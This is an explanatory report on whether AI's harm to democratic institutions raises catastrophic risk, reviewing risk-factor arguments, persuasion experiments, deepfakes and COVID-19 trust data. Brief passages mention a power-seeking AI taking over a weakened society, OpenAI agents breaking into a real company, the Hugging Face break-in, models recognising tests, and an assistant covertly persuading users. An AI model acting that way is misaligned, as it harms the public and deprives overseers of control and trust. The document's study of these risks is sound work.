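
Bengio planned for the possibility that a member would become authoritarian. If only one country had advanced AI and its democracy collapsed, the whole world could be in danger. In a network, the other members would have AI of similar power, which might deter the new regime from attacking or threatening them.

The network protects its other members much better than it protects the citizens of a member country whose democracy has fallen. A laboratory in Canada could help Canada resist a hostile neighbour, but it could do little for a judge arrested by that neighbour's police. Those citizens' protection would still depend on whether the AI refused illegal orders and whether their courts and opposition parties had kept access to it.

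The members would also have to agree that a country was no longer a democracy, and democracies rarely end on a clear date. The European Parliament began a procedure in 2018 that could suspend Hungary's voting rights in the EU, but seven years later the other governments had not suspended them. An umbrella organisation that moved as slowly would keep sharing its discoveries with a government that was dismantling its courts. Expelling that government would stop further sharing, but the government would keep every model and method it already had.

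Members could reduce this risk by keeping the most powerful models encrypted and requiring approval from several countries before anyone ran them. Belfield describes a similar lock for chips, which would allow a training run only after every party had agreed. The lock would stop a new dictator from using the shared model without the others' approval, but it could also let one member block the others in an emergency. Requiring four approvals out of five would prevent a single member from doing either. A government that had taken over a laboratory could still use the laboratory's chips and staff to build a new model.

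## The argument that damage to democracy raises catastrophic risk

Bengio's network of laboratories would limit what a failed democracy could do to its neighbours. Some researchers think that democratic harm adds to catastrophic risk much earlier, while elections continue and courts still sit. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI is damaging democratic institutions, or soon will.
2. Those institutions supply much of a society's response capacity, its ability to deal with serious dangers.
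3. A society with less response capacity is more likely to suffer a catastrophe.

If all three are true, democratic harm is a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to stop but does not itself cause one. A common example is a war between great powers. The war might not threaten humanity's survival, but it could push the countries involved to build or use weapons that do.

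### What the premises need

To show that AI damages democracy, researchers need evidence that citizens or officials became worse at judging, deciding or holding leaders to account, and that AI caused the change. Examples of fake videos are not enough. Americans were growing more polarised long before chatbots existed, so a fall in trust since chatbots arrived proves little by itself. Comparisons between similar people or places with different exposure to AI would be much more convincing.

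The claim about response capacity needs evidence that democratic institutions help societies respond to dangers, and that societies respond worse when those institutions weaken. Newspapers, courts and elections may help people notice a danger. But much of any response comes from engineers, doctors and civil servants, who might do their jobs just as well under an unelected government. The COVID-19 pandemic is the largest recent test of the claim.

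It seems obvious that a society that responds badly is in more danger, but this is hard to test for AI because no AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller disasters. Speed also matters, because people can organise a response to a danger that develops over months, but only earlier preparation helps against one that does its damage in hours.

The argument also depends on the size of these effects. If AI reduced trust slightly, the loss of trust slowed governments slightly, and the delay rarely changed the outcome, all three premises would be true but the added catastrophic risk would be small.

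### Four versions of the argument

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, set out a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any future breakthrough. They examine how AI changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and how it affects cybersecurity and the information people receive. In one of their paths to greater risk, social media algorithms favour content that provokes anger, which makes the public more polarised and less informed. Politicians become less willing to compromise, so parliaments struggle to pass laws on serious dangers. Disinformation also erodes trust in government, which weakens responses that depend on public cooperation. An AI arms race could take money and attention away from other dangers.

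By design, the paper covers little about AI's benefits, so it identifies ways in which AI could raise risk without showing that AI raises risk overall. One of its examples suggests that other causes matter more. Governments neglected the UN's Biological Weapons Convention for reasons unrelated to AI, leaving it with an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

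*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock breaks it. In the paper's example of an accumulative catastrophe, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Distrust hinders efforts to restore order, governments are too busy at home to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

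One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere. This explains how the damage would spread, but not why people could never recover, and connected countries can also help one another. The scenario also relies on blackouts across three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm the earlier weakening caused.

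Gradual damage is also difficult to measure. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a person who becomes isolated while using a chatbot. The chatbot may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. Li and colleagues rightly argue that a harm can be serious even if it is hard to see, but being hard to see isn't evidence that a harm exists. They present their work as a guide to what researchers should investigate.

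*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives more detail on how AI's harms could make one another worse. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Frequent cyberattacks and accidents could use up the money and staff that governments need for other dangers. Rich people could buy protection for themselves and lose interest in solving the problems. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problems are. A power-seeking AI would also find it easier to take over such a society, because the society might already have given AI systems a great deal of control and would be slower to recognise and resist an attempt.

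Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and he focuses on scenarios that go badly. He acknowledges that harms can also offset each other, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. The break-ins of 2026 had some of this effect. Amodei named the Hugging Face incident as one of his reasons for supporting slower development.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most radical version of the argument. It claims that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces them, elections may continue, but the government will have less reason to care what voters want. Competition makes this hard to resist, because a country that keeps people in these roles may fall behind one that doesn't.

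The argument's closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their citizens. Such states tend to be less accountable. There are exceptions such as Norway, which stayed democratic after finding oil, but it already had strong institutions and kept taxing its citizens. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI took over most of their work, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the government for money, and it would no longer need them for tax revenue.

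This argument doesn't need the premise about response capacity, because Kulveit and colleagues would regard citizens' permanent loss of control over their government as a catastrophe in itself. A highly automated government might detect diseases early and distribute vaccines quickly, so its response capacity could rise even as its citizens lost control of it. Evidence that automated governments handle emergencies well would therefore weaken Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument but not this one.

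### Seven ways for institutions to fail

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop in which citizens send votes, complaints and evidence to institutions, the institutions make decisions, and citizens see the results and respond. They identify seven ways AI could disrupt this loop and consider whether alignment (training models to behave as intended) would help.

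| Failure mode | What happens | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate covers a narrower range of ideas | Partly, but current safety training contributes to the problem |
| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots privately agree with each user, and opinions harden | Partly, if models flatter users less |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap AI-written submissions overwhelm officials | No |
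| Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than anyone can check it | Only against the most blatant fakes |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reliably establish why an AI system made a decision | Partly, if models explain themselves accurately |
| Normative centralisation | Governments buy models whose developers have chosen the values | No, because the model is working as intended |
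| Power concentration | AI replaces people whose cooperation governments used to need | No |

Belief homogenisation and belief reinforcement can happen together. People may adopt the same phrases and framings while becoming more certain of opposite conclusions.

AI could congest a bureaucracy by flooding it with public comments. Suppose an AI regulator with ten staff proposes a rule on safety testing and must read every comment. At five minutes each, 2,000 comments would take the team about two working days. If a campaign used AI to submit 200,000 comments, all different, the team would need nearly ten months. In that time, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete would double twice at the rate given in the UN panel's report.

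The regulator could use AI to sort the comments, but the system's mistakes would exclude some people's views. It could require a fee or a complicated form, which would favour companies with lawyers. Or it could ignore most of the comments and risk losing in court.

Suppose the rule survives and a company's model later causes an accident. The regulator asks why the company released the model and learns that another AI system had approved the test results. That system can produce an explanation, but nobody can confirm that the explanation matches how it reached its decision. The company refuses to share more because of trade secrets. The regulator may then be unable to prove that the company broke the rule.

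People can overload an office without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections. This shows that offices are vulnerable to overload, but not how much AI adds to the problem. A fake video from March 2022, in which Ukraine's president appeared to call for surrender, is limited evidence for the same reason. It diverted the government's attention early in the Russian invasion, but it predated widely available general-purpose AI tools, and officials quickly debunked it.

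Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven failures are already visible to some degree. They also propose simulations to answer questions such as how many AI-written comments would make a consultation useless. This basic question is still open, which suggests that little has been measured.

### How much could lost capacity matter?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how response capacity affects the risk. Let *h* be the chance that a serious hazard arises in a given year, and *c* the chance that society contains it. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is

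1 − (1 − *h*(1 − *c*))²⁰.

| Yearly chance of a hazard (*h*) | Chance of containing it (*c*) | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 88% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 80% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 80% | 3.9% |

If democratic harm cuts the chance of containment from 90% to 80%, the risk almost doubles, because the share of hazards that society fails to contain doubles from 10% to 20%. The result depends mainly on the size of that cut, which nobody has measured. If the chance fell only to 88%, the risk would rise to 4.7%.

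The starting point also matters. A fall from 50% to 40% would raise the risk from 18.2% to 21.5%, which is a similar increase in percentage points but a much smaller one in proportion. The yearly chance of a hazard matters less to the comparison because changing it affects both results roughly equally.

The formula treats each year as independent and assumes that democratic harm affects only containment. But a weakened regulator might also fail to prevent hazards, which would make the damage worse.

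Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using estimates like these to set policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of many similar events, but nobody has such records or a precise model for AI catastrophes. This is a good reason not to treat 3.9% or 7.7% as a forecast, but people can still use the formula to see which facts they would need to know.

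### Are healthy democracies safer?

A centralised state might respond to a danger faster than a democracy, because its leaders can close a laboratory without winning a vote or a court case. But it may be slower to notice the danger if officials are afraid to report bad news. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet authorities waited about 36 hours to begin evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat, then moved nearly 50,000 people out in an afternoon. Bengio thinks autocracies' decisions are less safe overall, but which system does better probably depends on whether the danger is harder to notice or harder to act against.

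Democracies can also use their capacity to create dangers. The United States built the first nuclear weapons, and its companies now lead in frontier AI. Healthy institutions help a society carry out its decisions, including a decision to race to develop a dangerous technology. In the calculation, if the competence that keeps containment at 90% also raised the yearly chance of a hazard from 2% to 4%, the risk would be 7.7%, the same as for the weakened society. Protecting democracy therefore cannot replace rules on AI development. This doesn't imply that weakening democracy would make anyone safer, because a weak state can race too.

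AI may also strengthen institutions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which people preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators. They also describe how Taiwan's government responded in 2024 to advertisements impersonating public figures that were spreading on social media. The government convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. A law followed with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

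Random selection also made it hard to flood the process with fake participants. But a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the law, let alone to the AI system. Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the paper, was Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024 and so had a stake in the project. Still, the case shows that the same technology can overload one consultation and speed up another, depending on how officials design them.

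### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI can damage democracy but doubt that this will lead to an existential catastrophe. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and worry most about people and companies using it for their own ends. In their reply to Kasirzadeh, they describe the resulting inequality, distrust and democratic decline as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

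They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building expertise in government, research on AI risks and international cooperation
- creating early warning systems, rules on reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers
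- encouraging competition, open models and a variety of regulators

They think people with very different views of AI could support everything except the last group, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control.

They mainly criticise "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, chip export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that these policies create single points of failure. If many services rely on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack all of those services, as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the restrictions fail because someone steals the model, a society that relied on them will have few other defences. And as training gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to enforce the restrictions.

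The writer Derek Thompson replied that AI's unpredictable abilities could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies sell. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions on the leading companies gain little time. They would rather governments adopted defences that work whether or not an attacker uses AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software.

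A few months could still be valuable because a software company can repair a flaw in that time, though a country cannot build a new disease detection system. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much compulsion governments should use, and for how long.

The earlier formula can express the dispute. Starting from a 2% yearly hazard and 80% containment, a restriction that halved the hazard would cut the 20-year risk from 7.7% to 3.9%. Raising containment to 90% through better resilience would do the same, and both together would cut the risk to about 2%. But if the restriction also reduced containment to 60%, because outside researchers and defenders lost access to good models, the risk would stay at 7.7%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to weaken containment in this way.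 Supporters of restrictions doubt that any defence could contain the worst hazards.

Their case is weaker if AI might escape human control. In 2025 they argued that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. People did discover the OpenAI agents' behaviour before giving them such power, but only after the agents had broken into a real company. Models' growing ability to recognise tests weakens the argument further.

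Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience also requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the United States has lost much of its ability to provide them after "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". Emergency orders are tempting because a president can issue them alone. If AI further weakens legislatures and agencies, governments may turn to measures that bypass democratic control, which would damage those institutions again.

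### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics worry instead that attention to future catastrophes lets companies and governments neglect the harm AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though a catastrophe could not be ruled out.

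Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they could not change them unnoticed to suit the results. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

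People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide between the two, although reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage.

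The experiments also didn't test what governments and funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the effects on political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention remain open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Citizens can worry about two things at once, but regulators have limited staff. For example, if a regulator assigns 15 of its 20 investigators to biological weapons, it has 5 left for everything else.

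If democratic harm raises catastrophic risk, the two camps have less to argue about, because some work on present harms would also help to prevent catastrophes. Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative view can reconcile them this way. Both camps would like this conclusion to be true, which is a reason to check its premises carefully. Some measures would be useful even if it were false. For example, a reporting law with a broad enough definition of an incident could cover both a chatbot that gives voters the wrong election date and an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers.

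## AI persuasion and elections

The argument that harm to democracy raises catastrophic risk assumes that AI is damaging democracy now or soon will. This assumption has been best studied in elections, because researchers have run large experiments on voters and officials count the votes. But AI content that reaches people may not convince them, and even if it does, they may not vote differently. It can also reduce their trust in elections without changing their other opinions.

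### How well chatbots persuade

Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans each chatted with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment and similar ones before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the American experiment, three rounds of messages moved support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) compares this with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

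The pro-Harris chatbot also raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. In Canada, a chatbot raised support for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a much larger British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, also found that facts mattered. The researchers had 19 models talk to 76,977 adults about 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Telling models to supply plenty of information worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals, but it also made them less truthful. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%, according to Science News'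 *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

In the British study, tailoring messages to voters' personal data added less than half a point to their effect, though many people fear that AI will win voters over this way. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from personalisation. It found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the model and the issue.

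AI now persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers.

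The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

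The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

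### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states spent four weeks getting used to it.

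For the next eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued with some participants about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It opposed each person's existing view, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change could be due to chance, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

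One reason for the difference is that the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the home page, but by the end 40% had still not seen basic income mentioned. Even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were short, typically totaling 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

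People exposed to covert persuasion also found the assistant more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. In May 2025, for example, xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

The experiment could understate what a determined company might do, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train the model to persuade. But persuasion should have been easier because they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

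### Why a large effect may not change an election

AI models can beat campaign advertisements in a direct comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found this with seven models and 19,145 people. But voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, a distinction that Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build into their comparison of chatbots with ordinary campaigning. A rough formula is

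change in support = share of voters reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to have a conversation with a chatbot that moves their support by 10 percentage points, and 40% of the effect survives until election day. Overall support then rises by 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points, or 4,000 votes out of 5 million. That would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes decided the US presidency, but few elections are so close, and the opposing campaign can also use a chatbot.

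The main obstacle to AI persuasion is reaching voters. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. People may also resent political messages from AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most experiments force participants to see the message and ignore whether participants consider such outreach legitimate.

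The company that runs a popular chatbot can reach voters more easily than a campaign can. If a third of voters used its assistant and covert persuasion shifted support among them by 1 percentage point, overall support would change by 0.33 points, four times as much as in the campaign example. AI companies would have an obvious interest in shifting opinion on AI regulation this way. But covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could look for it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers.

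### Fakes in real elections

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Government Technology put the number of voters called at about 5,000. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, needed only an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150 to make the recording, according to *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024). Starks was a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies. The FCC found that caller ID showed the phone number of a prominent local political figure.

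Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed to Biden's easy win. Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the calls, but Biden won by far more than 5,000 votes, so the calls could not have changed the result. But the League of Women Voters, which helps citizens to vote, said they left it scrambling to undo the damage.

Much of the harm in this case came from older technology. A good impressionist could have recorded the message, and it spread through ordinary phone lines with a false caller ID, so the authorities could enforce existing rules. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). But a jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according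 to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

Romania's case had much larger consequences, but AI's part in it is harder to establish. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled poorly, won the first round of the presidential election after his videos spread rapidly on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote two days before the run-off. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) describes a Russian operation that reportedly used AI and other digital tools to influence the result.

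The court's ruling mentioned AI, but the evidence that Romanian authorities published mainly concerned coordinated accounts, paid influencers and undeclared campaign money, not deepfakes. TikTok's recommendation system, which is a form of AI, helped spread the videos, but a similar campaign would have been possible before chatbots and image generators existed. It is unknown how many votes the campaign won. Millions of valid votes did not count, which could damage trust in elections whether or not the court was right.

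Counts of AI-made content have so far been lower than many people feared. The UN panel's figure was 82 deepfakes of public figures in a year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. These counts leave out fakes that nobody noticed or that people shared privately. They also predate the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how common fakes are now.

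Fear of fakes is much more widespread. In a 2025 survey that George and Klaus describe, 57% of Californians were very concerned about the influence of deepfakes and other AI content on elections, and only 8% were very confident that they could tell real content from fake.

### When politicians call real evidence fake

That uncertainty adds to the liar's dividend that the UN panel describes. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally in Detroit, although thousands had attended and reporters had filmed them.

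In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants learned about a real scandal, and some then saw the politician's denial. The denial raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed to do so when they had seen a video of it. The false denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

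These experiments took place before anyone could cheaply make convincing AI videos. If people stop treating video as strong evidence, denials may start to work against it too. That would make it harder to hold leaders to account, even if nobody ever made a successful deepfake of them.

### AI accounts that pretend to agree

An AI swarm is a group of AI agents that pose as different people, coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to how others respond, with little human supervision. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) worry that swarms could sway people by making a fringe opinion look like the majority view, because people take cues from what others seem to believe.

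Suppose someone thinks a rumour is equally likely to be true or false, then sees 20 accounts repeat it. They assume each account is independent and 1.2 times as likely to repeat the rumour if it is true than if it is false. The odds in favour of the rumour rise to 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, so the person becomes 97% sure. But if one operator controls all 20 accounts, the accounts together deserve no more weight than one, and the person should be only about 55% sure.

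Older influence campaigns often failed to reach many people. When Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could make such campaigns cheaper, more varied and harder to detect, but Schroeder and colleagues present the harm to democracy as conditional. Their strongest current example is a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. It seems to be aimed at the software that collects training data for AI models. The network is evidence that someone is trying to influence what chatbots tell people, but it is much weaker evidence that people's beliefs have changed.

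Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory to detect and document these campaigns. In an earlier version of their paper (2025), they wanted the UN to back it. Its board would have included government delegates, technical experts and civil society groups, and the observatory would have issued rapid warnings and kept a public database of confirmed incidents.

The 2026 version is a looser network of universities, non-profits and multilateral institutions. It would standardise evidence and help countries respond faster, while an impartial international body could investigate severe cross-border incidents. National regulators could then use the findings to justify penalties. The network could start without a vote in the General Assembly, and a government under suspicion would find it harder to block. But it would depend on data from social media platforms, which profit from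 activity on fake accounts and may not want to share the data. It would also need to make accusations carefully, since real citizens organising a campaign can look like a swarm.

### AI that helps people deliberate

AI can also improve political discussion. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave some participants in online political arguments an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase their messages. These participants' partners rated the conversations as better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Nobody's policy positions changed.

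Persuasion can be useful when people believe something false. Across nine trials cited by Velez and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a slightly larger effect than that of the open conversation about basic income. People may also be more open to opposing arguments when they think AI wrote them, as participants were in experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*

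California, like Taiwan, has used AI to consult citizens. Its Engaged California programme uses Claude and other tools to analyse what residents say they want. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes chatbots that explain public information to voters at each person's level, although the chatbots can invent facts or favour one side.

The doubts about laboratory evidence of harm apply equally to the evidence of these benefits. People who enjoy political arguments may not install an assistant that calms them down, and people who believe in conspiracies may avoid a chatbot that disagrees with them.

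### How well the evidence supports the premise

| Possible harm | Reach | Effect on beliefs | Effect on votes | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion by chatbots | Limited, because few people ask about elections | Large at first, then mostly fades | Changes stated intentions; real votes untested | Little evidence |
| Covert persuasion by chatbots | Potentially large for a popular assistant | Small in the one long experiment | Unknown | Users still trusted the assistant but were less willing to keep it |
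| Deepfakes | Thousands of people in New Hampshire; few known cases elsewhere | Little evidence outside experiments | No election clearly changed | Widespread worry, but unclear damage |
| False claims of fakery | Some prominent cases | Help politicians against written reports, but mostly not against video | Unknown | No fall in trust in the media in experiments |
| AI swarms | Some automated campaigns; full swarms remain mostly a forecast | Unknown | Unknown | Plausible but unmeasured |

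There is strong evidence that AI can change political opinions, but the evidence does not yet support the claim that AI has changed the result of a national election. That remains possible, because a small effect could decide a very close vote without anyone being able to prove it.

AI's effect on trust matters more to the wider argument about catastrophic risk than its effect on votes, because a society can elect the same government as before and still become less willing to believe its warnings. There is also the least evidence about trust. Most of the experiments measured opinions about a candidate or policy, and surveys that find people worried about deepfakes cannot show that AI made them trust institutions less. Elections also reveal little about some other ways AI could disrupt government, such as overloading public offices or replacing the people whose cooperation leaders need.

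## COVID-19 as a test of trust and polarisation

Even if AI reduces trust in institutions, this raises catastrophic risk only if societies with less trust cope worse in an emergency. The COVID-19 pandemic can help to test the premises about response capacity. It cannot show whether AI damages democracy, because it began almost three years before ChatGPT appeared.

### Why the pandemic is a fair test

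The same virus reached almost every country within months, and governments of every kind had to respond. Most of their measures depended on people's willingness to stay at home, wear masks or accept vaccines, so distrust could do serious damage. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than normally would have.

An AI emergency could move much faster than COVID-19 did. Governments had weeks to argue about closing schools, but an AI agent could spread through computer networks in hours. An AI emergency might also be harder to notice, as the Hugging Face break-in was, whereas a pandemic fills hospitals even if officials don't admit there is a problem.

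Billions of people had to change their behaviour to slow COVID-19, while a few companies and data centre operators might be able to shut down a dangerous AI model. Public trust would matter less for that decision, unless the shutdown cut off services people relied on. The comparison with COVID-19 is closest for a biological weapon made with AI's help, because that would also require a pandemic response.

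### Trust in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Official case numbers are unreliable because many countries tested few people, so the researchers estimated infections from deaths, hospital patients, reported cases and antibody surveys. They adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions that a government cannot quickly change, such as altitude, income and the seasons. They then checked whether the adjusted rates varied with 28 other indicators, one at a time.

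Countries where more people trusted the government had fewer infections. The link was stronger for interpersonal trust, the belief that most people can be trusted. If these links are causal, raising every less trusting country to Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections worldwide by 12.9%. Doing the same for interpersonal trust would have cut them by 40.3%.

Higher trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates in richer countries, where people could get vaccines. It was not associated with a lower risk of death among infected people, a risk that depended heavily on age. Trust therefore seems to have helped by slowing the spread of the virus rather than by improving treatment.

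Bollyky and colleagues did not design the study to find causes, so the links may not be causal. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some governments may have earned trust by controlling the virus. Countries with low interpersonal trust also tend to have more inequality and corruption, which could affect infections in other ways. Reaching Denmark's level of trust would be an enormous change for most countries. Based on these figures, if AI lowered trust in government slightly, the effect on infections would probably be small.

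Two expert ratings of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic, the Global Health Security Index and WHO's own evaluations, had no meaningful link with infections or with the death rate among infected people. The United States had the highest score on the index in 2019. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on such measures but had low adjusted rates of both infection and death.

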